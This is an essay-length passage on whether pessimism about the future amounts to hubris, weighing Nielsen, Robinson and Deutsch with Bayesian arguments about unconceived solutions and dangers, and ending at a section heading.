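# Is pessimism about the future a form of hubris? Weighing optimism against unsolved problems

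## What the charge of hubris says

Critics of pessimism say that it often involves hubris, because pessimists are more confident in their knowledge of the possible solutions than is justified. A person may expect a large problem such as nuclear war, climate change or dangerous new technology to go unsolved because they know of no answer. But somebody else may have an answer they have not heard of, or may find one later.

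The scientist Michael Nielsen (2009) made the charge in a two-paragraph blog post, *Pessimism as hubris*. He admitted to feeling pessimistic about securing the world's nuclear materials and about climate change simply because he could see no way to solve either problem. But a solution, he argued, might come from a direction he did not expect or had never heard of. He remembered that school discussions of nuclear war in the early 1980s were always dark, and that nobody anticipated the whole eastern bloc would break up within years. He called such pessimism an act of hubris only "sometimes", and he described the opposite error as the foolish optimism of "someone will save us!" He wanted people to keep some pessimism so that they would stay motivated to act, since disaster has overtaken some civilizations.

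Fifteen years later he made the claim a little stronger. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) wrote that there is "often a type of hubris in pessimism", because people easily confuse not knowing of a solution with there being none. He again drew part of his evidence from his own life. He grew up worrying about the ozone hole, acid rain, overpopulation, peak oil and several other threats. Many of his teachers thought these might kill hundreds of millions of people or more, and in his twenties he realized that many of the predictions had not come true. But he does not mean that taking a danger seriously is hubris. He thinks that science and technology, on their present course, will probably turn up cheap recipes for mass destruction, and his "wise optimism" starts from accepting that such risks are real.

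Nathan Robinson went further in a 2017 essay for the magazine Current Affairs. He argued that to believe doom is unavoidable, people have to think they know every path humanity could take, which nobody does. People treat "I can't conceive of X" as if it meant "X can't happen", although much more may be possible than humans can imagine. Robinson made the same argument against optimists, who in his view also claim foresight that nobody can have. He preferred hope, by which he meant admitting that one does not know the future and trying to make it good.

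### Sometimes, often, always

One clear case is enough to show that pessimism is sometimes hubris, and Nielsen offers his own. He was pessimistic because he saw no solution, but that did not justify his pessimism. People clearly do reason this way at times.

"Often" is a claim about frequency. To establish it, someone would have to take a fair sample of pessimists, examine their reasons, and find that a large share had overrated their knowledge of the possible solutions. Nielsen has not done this. His list of childhood fears is a start, but it is one person's list, and a proper count would also include the warnings that turned out to be right. Nielsen himself recalled some of these in *Which Future?* (2026), writing that critics of asbestos, leaded gasoline and CFCs (the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer) had little influence at the time, and that millions suffered. Predictions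 can also fail despite good reasoning or come true by luck, so a tally of failed ones is only indirect evidence for the charge of hubris, which is about the grounds for a belief.

Robinson's claim amounts to saying that pessimism is always hubris, but only in the far smaller number of people who think disaster certain, since they claim to know that no way out exists. (Even they could know this without surveying every path, if a general law ruled them all out.) The charge does not apply to someone who thinks disaster probable. A forecaster who says 90% has left 10% for everything they failed to imagine. Robinson overlooks this when he adds that any talk of the world having a "trajectory" takes a phenomenal amount of confidence in one's own powers of prediction. People can extrapolate a trend and attach wide margins of error to it, and Robinson himself concedes that acting at all requires some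 predictions.

So the version that sounds strongest is the easiest to defend, but it is of limited use against a pessimist who isn't certain. Nielsen's claim about what is "often" true is the one worth testing.

### Four things people call pessimism

Most people use "pessimism" to mean a forecast. The philosopher Mara Van Der Lugt, in *Pessimism*, describes a standard view in which an optimist believes that things will get better and a pessimist believes that they will get worse. The charge of hubris concerns a slightly narrower belief, which can be called forecast pessimism: that a bad outcome is likely, or that a given problem will probably not be solved. The charge applies when a forecaster is confident because they have failed to think of a solution. It does not apply when the confidence has another basis, such as a long record of similar problems going unsolved, or good evidence that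 nobody will pay for a remedy everyone knows about.

Forecasts also vary in strength. John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* distinguishes optimists who think a good future is certain from those who think it probable or merely possible, and the same scale works for pessimists. Danaher quotes Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, as saying he was sure people would invent their way out of climate change. That forecast is near the certain end of the scale, and it is open to the same complaint about unearned confidence. In *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible* (2007), the physicist David Deutsch holds that solutions are always possible, but a person could agree and still expect a particular problem to go unsolved.

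Fatalism is a different belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, the word ordinarily means resignation to events that seem inevitable, while philosophers usually mean the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. In disputes about disaster, the relevant kind is the belief that a bad outcome will come whatever anyone does. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) recounts Cicero's report that the Greeks called one argument for fatalism the "idle argument" because the people it persuaded could end up doing nothing. Fatalism need not be gloomy. Danaher, following the philosopher Paul Prescott, points out that the future might be fixed and very good. The gloomy kind is the clearest target for the charge of hubris, since the fatalist has in effect ruled out that anyone's efforts, including those of people not yet born,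 could prevent the bad outcome.

Pessimism can also be a mood. Michael Stevenson (2018), in *Hope & Despair*, describes one he calls foreboding, a feeling that something is about to go badly wrong. A mood is not a claim, so it cannot be overconfident, but it can lead a person to make a forecast, which is open to criticism like any other.

Philosophers use "optimism" and "pessimism" in yet another sense. Van Der Lugt traces the words to the early eighteenth century, when Jesuits coined "optimism" to mock Leibniz's doctrine that this is the best of all possible worlds, and "pessimism" for the opposing view. The quarrel was over whether life contains more good than bad. Pierre Bayle, on the pessimistic side, thought that one hour of real suffering outweighs five or six comfortable days. O'Donnell (2022), in *Pessimism, Political Critique, and the Contingently Bad Life*, defends a modern form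 of this pessimism. He says readers mistake it for fatalism because pessimists often present the obstacles to a good life as built into the human condition. He prefers a strand that blames political and economic arrangements, which people could change.

The charge of hubris mostly does not apply to this philosophical pessimism, because whether life contains more bad than good does not depend on whether someone will solve a given problem. A critic could still call the view overconfident for another reason. David Hume, whom O'Donnell quotes, doubted that anyone could add up all the happiness and misery in the world and compare the totals. But many philosophical pessimists are more modest about the future than the charge implies. Van Der Lugt says that most of them expect nothing at all and refuse only to take progress for granted. Robinson could accept that position, though he would dislike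 being called a pessimist.

### A bleak forecast without fatalism

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* (Allison, 2012) reports that President John F. Kennedy put the odds of the standoff turning into a war at "between 1 in 3 and even". The war might have killed more than 200 million people.

Rather than give up, Kennedy asked a dozen or so advisers for every option they could think of, including doing nothing, and for the pros and cons of each. His adviser Theodore Sorensen described the deliberations in a talk at the JFK Library (2007). An air strike was the early favourite, but when Kennedy asked whether it would destroy all the missiles, the Air Force thought it could get about four-fifths of them. Support later moved to a naval blockade, which Kennedy chose. The crisis ended when the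 Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted an American offer not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed the missiles.

Comparing options in this way makes sense only for someone who thinks they carry different odds. If P(D | a) is the probability of disaster D when people take action a, a fatalist believes that P(D | a) is close to 1 for every available a. A forecast pessimist believes only that P(D) is high, where P(D) is the average of P(D | a) over the actions people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take each one. Someone who puts P(D) at 95% can still work hard if they think one of the possible actions would lower the probability of disaster to 60%.

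### Measuring confidence

Kennedy's figure was a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. War did not come, but one case cannot show whether he overestimated the danger, because an event with a one-in-three chance fails to happen two times out of three.

Judging a person's credences requires comparing many of them with the results. A forecaster is well calibrated if the two match, so that about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance happen. A forecaster is overconfident if their credences are more extreme than the results warrant, for example if only 60% of the things they call 90% likely happen. People can also be overconfident that things won't happen. Someone who gives each of a hundred dangers a 1% chance is overconfident about safety if ten of them occur.

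A base rate is how often something has happened in a class of comparable past cases. If 30 of 200 similar projects finished on time, the base rate is 15%, which is a sensible starting estimate before considering what makes the next project special. Choosing the class is difficult. Sorensen remarked that in 1962 there had never been a nuclear confrontation, so Kennedy had no base rate for his exact situation. A wider class, such as all earlier crises between great powers, would have given him one, but most of those crises predated nuclear weapons.

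Suppose a person has a credence of 90% that every known approach to some problem will fail. The problem will stay unsolved only if every unconceived solution, meaning a workable answer that this person has not thought of or heard of, also fails to materialize. Suppose they put the chance of that at 70%, assuming the known approaches fail. Their credence that the problem stays unsolved should then be 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The charge of hubris is that the pessimist leaves out the second factor, in effect setting it to 1, and reports 90%.

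We cannot tell from the final number alone whether a forecaster has made this mistake. Someone who considered unconceived solutions may still arrive at a pessimistic 63%, while someone who arrives at a mild 20% may have ignored them completely. The charge of hubris is a reason to put the second factor below 1, but it does not establish the figure of 70%. Whether the right value is 0.99 or 0.3 depends on the problem, and most of the practical disagreement is about that value.

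### Odds, actions and attitudes

Writers on optimism and pessimism tend to conflate three questions: how likely a solution is, what people should do in the meantime, and what attitude will help them do it. Nielsen does this in his 2009 post. He recommends optimism because there is more ingenuity in the world than anyone is aware of, which is a point about how likely a solution is. He recommends some pessimism because it keeps people motivated, which is a point about attitude. Both points may be right, but they concern different questions and so can't be weighed against each other.

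Robinson makes a similar jump. He calls pessimism a kind of suicide, arguing that people who think they are doomed will not struggle. That may be a good reason to resist despair, but it is not evidence of how likely the disaster is, except where giving up would itself change the odds. Danaher raises the related possibility that, if a good outcome is possible and human effort can help bring it about, people ought to stay optimistic because optimism encourages the effort. Van Der Lugt answers that the worry about motivation applies equally to optimists, since someone convinced that everything will turn out fine also has little reason to act. She thinks the real disagreement is over whether people are paralysed more by dwelling on what they can do or on what they cannot. That is a question for psychologists, and the answer may well differ from person to person.

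Nielsen's closing example shows why it helps to keep the questions separate. The physicist Richard Feynman, back from working on the atomic bomb, sat in a New York restaurant picturing the buildings in ruins, and thought that people building a bridge were crazy. Almost forty years later he said he had been wrong and was glad they had gone ahead. Feynman's pessimism was mistaken, as Nielsen says, but his forecast may have been reasonable. Even if a 50% chance of nuclear war had been a fair estimate, the bridge would still have been worth building, because the city was just as likely to survive, and people would then need to cross the river.

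## From "I know of no solution" to "there is no solution"

People who make the charge of hubris rarely write their argument out in full. In numbered steps it looks like this:

1. I know of no solution to the problem.
2. My knowledge covers only a small part of what other people know or will find out.
3. So my ignorance is weak evidence that no solution exists.
4. So I would be unjustified in feeling confident that the problem will go unsolved.

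Step 1 can be true of people in different positions. Some have no ideas, some have several but expect each to fail, and others know of a remedy that would work but doubt that governments will ever agree to pay for it. Telling this last group that a clever engineer may turn up doesn't help, because they don't think engineering is what's missing. If they turn out to be wrong, it will be because politics or prices changed.

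An afternoon's reading is sometimes enough to make step 1 false. Nielsen pictures the typical speaker as someone who knows of no solution and whose friends don't either. Asking friends widens the search less than it seems to, because friends tend to have read the same books.

Step 2 makes claims about what other people already know and what they will discover. We can check only the first by asking around, and even then some of the answers may be out of reach. Somebody who worried about the ozone layer around 1980 might have seen no way to do without CFCs. But Nielsen recounts that DuPont, their largest manufacturer, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade before it supported replacing them.

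People also vary greatly in how much of the relevant knowledge they have. A layperson who worries about asteroid strikes knows a tiny fraction of what specialists know. A specialist who has spent thirty years in a field of two hundred people may know nearly every approach anyone has tried. Step 2 is true of her mainly because she doesn't know what people will discover next.

### When not knowing is good evidence

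Someone who looks in the fridge and sees no milk has good reason to think there is none, because they would probably have seen it. Seeing no bacteria gives them no reason to think there are none, because bacteria are too small to see. Step 3 likewise depends on the probability, d, that the person would know of a solution if there were one.

Suppose a person starts out thinking it as likely as not that a solution exists, and then notes that they know of none. They were certain to know of none if no solution exists, and had a 1 − d chance of missing it if one does. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences on evidence, their credence that a solution exists should move from 0.5 to (1 − d) / (2 − d). This is 0.49 when d = 0.05, so their ignorance is very weak evidence that no solution exists, but it is 0.09 when d = 0.9, which makes their ignorance strong evidence.

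Few individuals have a d of 0.9 for a large problem, but a community of researchers might. Suppose a hundred able people search hard, each with an independent 5% chance of finding the solution if it exists. The chance that they would all miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If they all fail, a credence of 0.5 that a solution exists should fall to roughly the same figure.

Researchers are seldom that independent. They learn from the same textbooks, compete for the same grants and may all share a false assumption. If there is a 30% chance that such an assumption hides the solution from all of them, the chance that they all miss it is at least 30%, however many there are. The credence of 0.5 that a solution exists should then fall only to about 0.23. Adding a few researchers from a different field might change this far more than adding another thousand with the same training.

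An outsider also needs to know that the search took place. If researchers publish their failures, other people can see how many approaches they tried and how hard they pushed each one. If they don't, silence could mean a hundred failed attempts or no attempts. Companies and armies keep some of their successes secret too, which makes silence less informative still. (A proof that no solution is possible would settle the matter without any count of searchers.)

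Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Weak evidence barely changes a person's credence, which may already have been low. Suppose someone gave a solution a 10% chance because similar problems have mostly gone unsolved, and then noted that they knew of no solution, with d = 0.05. Their credence should fall to about 9.5%. They are still pessimistic, and reasonably so if the 10% was well founded.

So the argument works only against people who have no other grounds for their confidence, and it gives nobody a reason for optimism. Someone who drops a bad argument for 90% still needs a way to reach a better number.

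### Possibilities that nobody has listed

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford examined a similar gap in science, between "we have ruled out the alternatives" and "there are no alternatives". Scientists often settle on a theory by eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022), in a seminar handout on Stanford's work, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. The method is reliable only if the scientists have thought of all the plausible competitors. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already doubted that anyone could "dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable".

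Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly overlooked theories that fitted the evidence of their day about as well as the ones they accepted, and that later generations adopted some of those overlooked theories. For example, the observations that supported Newton's mechanics in 1700 would have fitted Einstein's relativity too, but nobody had conceived of relativity. Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and he concluded that today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived rivals.

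A pessimist who lists the possible remedies for a problem, finds a fault in each and concludes that nothing will work is also reasoning by elimination. This proves little if the list is incomplete.

But even if scientists constantly overlook good theories, good solutions that nobody has thought of may be much rarer. An unconceived theory only has to fit the evidence to become a rival, whereas a solution has to work, and people have to find it in time, pay for it and persuade others to use it.

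Stanford's history also covers science in general, while a forecaster usually wants to know about one problem. According to *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), a reply to Stanford, the historical record gives no evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in any particular domain, and scientists may eventually find evidence that none remain. If that is right, a forecaster can't conclude that a particular area holds a surprise just because people are often surprised. They have to ask how thoroughly people have searched that area.

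In probability theory, the usual way to allow for unlisted possibilities is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". Credences over a complete list of exclusive possibilities must add up to 1, so a forecaster who leaves out "something else" has in effect given it a credence of zero.

It is hard to say how much credence to give "something else". The economist G. L. S. Shackle, who called it the residual hypothesis, gave up on probability for such cases and proposed measuring how much each outcome would surprise a person. Unlike probabilities, degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a person can add a new possibility without having to rate the others less likely.

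The catch-all, "something nobody has thought of", also makes it hard to learn from evidence. If ten years pass without a breakthrough, an engineer can estimate how likely that would be if a named approach were sound, and lower their confidence in it accordingly. Bayes' theorem requires the same estimate for the catch-all, but no one knows how long an idea nobody has thought of should take to appear.

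Many philosophers conclude that catch-alls are defective, and that orthodox Bayesian theory therefore can't describe what happens when people become aware of new possibilities. De Canson rejects this in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. In her view, people who become aware of a new possibility have become better at telling possibilities apart. For example, someone in 1920 who hoped for "a safer refrigerant" could not have distinguished a future with CFCs from one with some other gas, but later chemists could. The chemists divided up a possibility that was already there. If she is right, people can reasonably give some credence to a solution they can't describe, although they still have to decide how much.

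Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a puzzle that suggests how people might judge how much to allow for possibilities they are unaware of. People can't control which possibilities these are, and they are surprised whenever they become aware of a new one. Yet they apparently learn which situations are more likely to surprise them in this way. A builder who renovates old houses can't list in her quote the unforeseen problems she will find behind the walls. But she has opened enough walls to know that old houses produce more nasty surprises than new ones, so she adds a larger reserve to the budget.

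A forecaster could try to do the same for solutions by collecting past problems that resemble the present one, finding out which remedies informed people were discussing at the time, and counting how often the eventual remedy was not among them. If it was missing in 12 of 40 cases, 30% is a reasonable starting credence that the present problem has a solution nobody has thought of yet.

This would be hard to do well. People forget which ideas were already in circulation, so remedies look more surprising afterwards than they were. A sample of mostly solved problems would make the figure too high. And nobody has hundreds of problems like climate change to learn from, the way the builder can learn from opening hundreds of walls in similar houses.

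### A worked example with invented numbers

The earlier forecaster gives the known approaches to a problem a 0.1 chance of success and an approach nobody has thought of yet a 0.3 chance. The chance of a solution is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, not 0.1.

Solutions can go wrong, however. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were safer in the home. Nielsen notes that it took decades to understand what CFCs were doing to the ozone layer. If the forecaster assumes a 0.3 chance that an unforeseen danger will defeat whatever solution people find, the chance of a lasting solution is 0.37 × 0.7, or about 0.26.

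All of these inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. In every row below, the known approaches have a 0.1 chance of success.

| Chance that an unconceived solution works | Chance of a danger that defeats it | Chance of a lasting solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

In the last row, a forecaster who overlooked both unconceived solutions and unconceived dangers would still get the right answer, because the two omissions cancel out.

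Multiplying the numbers assumes that the events are independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely. They probably aren't, because if a problem is unusually hard, known and unconceived approaches will both tend to fail. But this hardly matters at the first step. If the known approaches succeed only in cases where an unconceived one would too, the chance of a solution is 0.3. If the two never succeed together, it is 0.4. So 0.37 is off by at most 0.07, provided that the 0.1 and the 0.3 are right.

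The assumption matters much more once the danger is included. If the danger appears only in cases where people would have failed anyway, the chance of a lasting solution stays at 0.37, but if it appears only in cases where they would have succeeded, the chance falls by 0.30 to 0.07. There is some reason to fear a link of the second kind, because a discovery powerful enough to solve a large problem may well be powerful enough to cause one.

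A forecaster also has to decide where to stop in the sequence of problems and solutions. People eventually replaced the dangerous CFCs with another family of gases, HFCs. If there is an even chance of repairing a solution that has run into trouble, the 0.26 rises to about 0.31. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so replacing CFCs left another problem to solve.

People seem to base numbers like these on whatever they know about. Nielsen suspects that many economists find threats to humanity's survival unconvincing because they have less feeling than physicists and chemists for how much potential is hidden in the physical world. He adds that physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about economics and scarcity. So a physicist may put the chance of a danger nobody has thought of high and underrate how well people adapt when something becomes scarce or expensive, while an economist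 may do the reverse. Each could be right about the part they know best and still get the final figure badly wrong.

### "I see no route to disaster"

Each step of the original argument is just as strong or as weak if we replace "solution" with "route to disaster". A person who can't see how something could go wrong has learned very little if they would have missed the danger even if it existed.

Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser to President Truman, made this mistake about the atomic bomb. According to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he assured Truman that the bomb would never work, and said he was speaking "as an expert in explosives". Earlier in his career he had been an instructor in physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis. But in his earlier essay, Nielsen argues that the bomb really was implausible to anyone who didn't know the relevant physics.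 It meant destroying a city by bringing together two inert lumps of material in the right way, each small enough for one person to carry.

Leahy's expertise probably made things worse. If someone had invented a much more powerful chemical explosive, he would very likely have heard about it and understood it, so his d was high for chemical explosives. It was close to zero for a weapon that got its energy from atomic nuclei, but he spoke about the atomic bomb with the confidence he had earned on chemical explosives. He could have learned that he was wrong from the physicists building the bomb, who knew things he didn't.

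The designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1954, had nobody better informed to ask. Nielsen (2026) reports in *Which Future?* that they expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers believed that only lithium-6 would add to the yield. The other isotope, lithium-7, turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused many deaths, though the number is disputed.

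Here a group of outstanding scientists all relied on the same mistaken assumption, so having many searchers is less reassuring than it looks. The designers knew the lithium-7 was there and had an opinion about what it would do, so the danger was not entirely unconceived. Many real surprises probably happen this way, with people knowing about every relevant part but being wrong about one of them.

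The discovery about lithium-7 also mattered for other bombs. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether a maxim of conservative change applies when people become aware of a possibility for the first time. The maxim is roughly that people who learn something should hold fixed any credences it doesn't directly affect. A simple way to apply it would be to make room for the new possibility by shrinking all the old credences in proportion. That would have been a poor response to Castle Bravo, because anyone who had estimated the yield of another bomb containing lithium-7 needed to raise that estimate too, and had reason to trust the whole method of calculation less. Similarly, a forecaster who learns of one danger they had missed should often raise their credence that there are others.

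Once somebody has thought of a danger, people can at least investigate it. Nielsen recounts that in 1946 physicists studied whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They concluded that it would not, and they were right. More recently, curiosity led some biologists to work towards elements of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists came to believe that immune systems would fail to recognize such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. Nielsen writes that many of the researchers publicly gave up the work and explained the danger in the journal Science.

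Both mistakes about imagination appear in the dispute over superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen writes that the "decels", who want to slow or stop its development, complain that their opponents can't show them a concrete, plausible path to safety. The "accels", who want to speed it up, complain that nobody can show them such a path to doom. He calls this a "strange mirror-image lack of imagination" and thinks both complaints are fair but neither settles the question.

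Nielsen is right that neither side can infer "there is no path" from "you have shown me no path". But people who ask for a path aren't always making that inference. An aviation regulator who grounds a new aircraft until the manufacturer shows it is safe doesn't have to believe it will crash. Likewise, someone who is told to give up a valuable technology can ask what the danger is without claiming there is none. Both demands are about who should have to prove what before people go ahead.

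Nielsen himself has also relied on a solution nobody had yet conceived, and been disappointed. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he says that for decades he hoped and believed that unexpected progress would make his worries about superintelligent AI obsolete, as had happened with several of his childhood fears. By 2023 the problem seemed to him to be rapidly getting worse. His experience illustrates that a 0.3 chance of such a solution arriving leaves a 0.7 chance that it won't, though one case doesn't prove much and the solution could still arrive.

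### Does imagining the future make people too pessimistic?

David Deutsch thinks that the mistakes about solutions and about dangers are asymmetrical. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that trying to foresee what nobody can know "creates a bias towards pessimism". Forecasters have to imagine the future using today's knowledge, but the people who live in that future will know more, and will solve some of their problems with ideas that no present-day forecaster could have listed.

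Deutsch's example is the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in an 1894 address at the University of Chicago that the chance of new discoveries ever replacing the fundamental laws of physics was exceedingly remote, and that future discoveries would have to be looked for in the sixth decimal place. Relativity and quantum theory arrived within a few decades. Deutsch points out that something like the expansion of the universe had never occurred to Michelson, so he had not judged it improbable.

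This is a good example of what happens when a forecaster leaves out the catch-all, but it does not show a bias towards pessimism. Michelson underestimated how much people would discover; he didn't predict a disaster. Nielsen points out that quantum mechanics helped lead to semiconductors, much of modern molecular biology and nuclear weapons. A forecast of the twentieth century based on the physics of 1894 would have left out both the transistor and the hydrogen bomb.

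It is also odd to claim to know which way one's own forecasts are biased. A forecaster who knows that their estimates are too gloomy can raise them until they no longer know which way they err. They can give some credence to "a technology that does away with this problem", even if they can't describe the technology. Deutsch could answer that nobody knows how far to raise the estimates, because nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. But if so, it is hard to see how he can know that the missing knowledge would improve the outlook.

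He needs a further premise for that, that new knowledge will bring more help than harm. His principle of optimism, that insufficient knowledge causes all evils, comes close to supplying it. If the principle is true, enough knowledge would cure any evil, including those that earlier discoveries made possible. But it does not follow that people will learn how to prevent a harm before they learn how to cause it. Eighty years after physicists worked out how to build nuclear weapons, nobody can reliably protect a city from them.

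Nielsen treats the balance of help and harm as an empirical question about the universe we happen to live in. He thinks that so far, the good and bad results of any deep understanding have been thoroughly mixed. He also points out that defences don't automatically improve as fast as people discover new threats. A defence often requires a whole society to coordinate, which it can do only as fast as its institutions can act.

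Some evidence also supports Deutsch. Science and technology have given individuals far more power over the past four centuries, yet Nielsen observes that violence between people has gradually fallen and safety has generally increased. He takes seriously the common explanation that people's ability to cooperate and build institutions has grown faster than their ability to do damage. A forecaster in 1600 who foresaw the weapons but not the institutions would have been much too pessimistic.

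How far Deutsch is right depends on what a person is forecasting. Someone who asks whether people will solve a particular problem, such as a food shortage, already knows the danger, and what they can't foresee is mostly solutions. Their forecast will tend to be too pessimistic unless they correct for this, although a solution may bring a danger of its own. Someone who asks whether the next hundred years will go well can't foresee the new dangers or the new solutions, so there is no general reason to expect their forecast to be too pessimistic.

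## Impossible problems, soluble problems and deadlines

A pessimist can sometimes know that a problem has no solution without checking every possible solution, because something rules them all out at once. But people call things "impossible" in at least four situations, and only two of them justify that confidence.

Some problems are logically impossible to solve. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that nobody can write a checker that works out, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to write a second program that takes any program's code, checks whether that program stops when run on its own code, and does the opposite, running forever if the checker's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When this second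 program runs on its own code, the checker's answer is wrong either way. So no such checker can exist, and no future discovery will change that.

Physical law rules out other things. A perpetual motion machine of the simplest kind would do useful work forever without a supply of energy, which contradicts the conservation of energy. A patent examiner can reject a design for one without finding the flaw in its arrangement of wheels and magnets. Her grounds are slightly weaker than Turing's, because physicists could be wrong about the law, but few claims about the world have better support.

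Some things are impossible only with present means. A spacecraft could reach the nearest star within a century if it travelled at a little over 4% of the speed of light, and no known law of physics prevents that. But the Voyager 1 probe, at about 17 kilometres a second, would need some 75,000 years to cover the distance, and nobody today can build a spacecraft that comes close to the required speed.

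Finally, a problem may just be unsolved. Deutsch told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that he sees nothing in present biology to suggest a law that limits the human lifespan. But he allowed that there may be a deep, undiscovered reason why people will always age. Unsolved problems sometimes turn out to be impossible. Starting with the Greeks, geometers spent about two thousand years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and straightedge, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there isn't one.

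A proof or a law rules out only what it covers. Programmers can still check many particular programs for endless loops, and the conservation of energy doesn't stop anyone from finding a cheap source of energy. So a pessimist who appeals to a law has to show that it forbids the goal, not just one way of reaching it. A possible example comes from a commenter on *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, an online discussion of one of Deutsch's talks, who argues that a population that keeps growing exponentially must eventually outrun its resources, because even people spreading out at the speed of light could not reach new resources exponentially fast.

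Few practical problems are like that. Neither logic nor any known law of physics rules out a solution to climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

### Clarke's law

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought scientists were bad at judging what is impossible. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962) he discussed what became known as his first law. A distinguished but elderly scientist who says that something is possible is almost certainly right, but one who says that something is impossible is very probably wrong. (In physics, he joked, "elderly" means over thirty.)

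Clarke described two ways experts go wrong. In a "failure of nerve", they have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept the conclusion. His example was the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued in the early 1900s that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine. In December 1903 the Wright brothers flew an aircraft built of spruce and cotton cloth, with a petrol engine. According to Clarke, Newcomb then conceded that a machine might just carry a pilot, but not a passenger as well.

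A "failure of imagination" happens when experts reason well from the known facts but don't allow for a vital one that nobody has discovered yet. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. He was right about the methods of the time, which used far more energy than they released. But five years later chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and in December 1942 a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear chain reaction.

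So Newcomb was wrong about what people could do with the means they already had, while Rutherford was roughly right about that but wrong about what they would discover next. A pessimist can guard against Newcomb's mistake by talking to people trying to build the thing. Nobody could have told Rutherford about fission in 1933, so the only protection against his mistake is to assign some probability to solutions nobody has thought of yet.

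Clarke's law summarizes some famous mistakes, and nobody has measured how often it holds. Few people remember the physicists who correctly told inventors that their perpetual motion machines wouldn't work. To test the law, someone would have to collect scientists' claims of impossibility before anyone knew whether they were right. The law also doesn't predict when possible things will happen. A chart of the future in Clarke's book had people colonizing other planets by about 2000. He was wrong about the date, though he may well have been right that people can do it.

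### Whatever the laws of nature permit

Deutsch goes much further than Clarke. *The Beginning of Infinity*, Nat Eliason's notes on Deutsch's book, quotes his claim that every physical transformation, to be performed in a given time with given resources, is either impossible because the laws of nature forbid it or "achievable, given the right knowledge". On this view, people could learn to do anything the laws of nature allow.

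To show why, Deutsch supposes there is such a thing. Every attempt at it would fail, whatever the people involved knew. That would be a testable regularity in nature. He thinks every regularity has an explanation, and this one's would be a law of nature or would follow from one, so the laws would forbid the thing after all.

Deutsch, in *The Principle of Optimism*, the end of the book's ninth chapter, applies the claim to disease. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics rules out turning that object into the same person in good health. So there is a way to do it, in other words a cure, even if nobody has found it. (He makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge that makes up a patient's personality.)

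To conclude that insufficient knowledge causes all evils, he must also assume, and openly does, that the limits set by the laws of physics are not necessarily evils. If physics will eventually make life impossible everywhere in the universe, as many cosmologists expect, some people would call that an evil that no knowledge can cure. But this objection hardly matters for the problems of the next few centuries.

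It matters more that a solution can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a safe has a 12-digit combination. Opening it within a minute is achievable given the right knowledge, but a thief who tries one combination a second might need more than 30,000 years. Deutsch would probably tell the thief to find another way in, such as drilling through the door or befriending the owner. But some problems can be solved in very few ways, and we can't tell from his argument whether we are facing one of them.

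Deutsch also claims that people can find the knowledge they need. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told the science writer John Horgan that by optimism he means that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge and that reason and science can supply that knowledge. He gave no date, and he doesn't need one, because he doesn't present optimism as a forecast. In the book he calls it "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". He says that when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time", never because the gods are punishing them or because human reason has reached its limit.

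This is a good answer to some kinds of fatalism, but a forecast pessimist can accept all of it. The critique *Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity* makes a similar point. It objects to using one's own incredulity as an argument for pessimism, but finds incredulity just as useless for predicting boundless progress.

Deutsch comes closer to discussing the odds when he says that calling a problem hard doesn't mean people are unlikely to solve it, since mathematicians solve hard problems all the time and leave some easy ones alone because they are boring. Difficulty can even attract people. When Kennedy said in 1962 that Americans had chosen to go to the Moon because it was hard, he knew that the rocket would need alloys nobody had invented yet.

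Deutsch is right that a forecaster should ask how much effort a problem will attract. But if two problems attract the same effort, the harder one will usually take longer, which matters when there is a deadline. Kennedy promised a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and his engineers managed it with five months to spare.

### Solved too late

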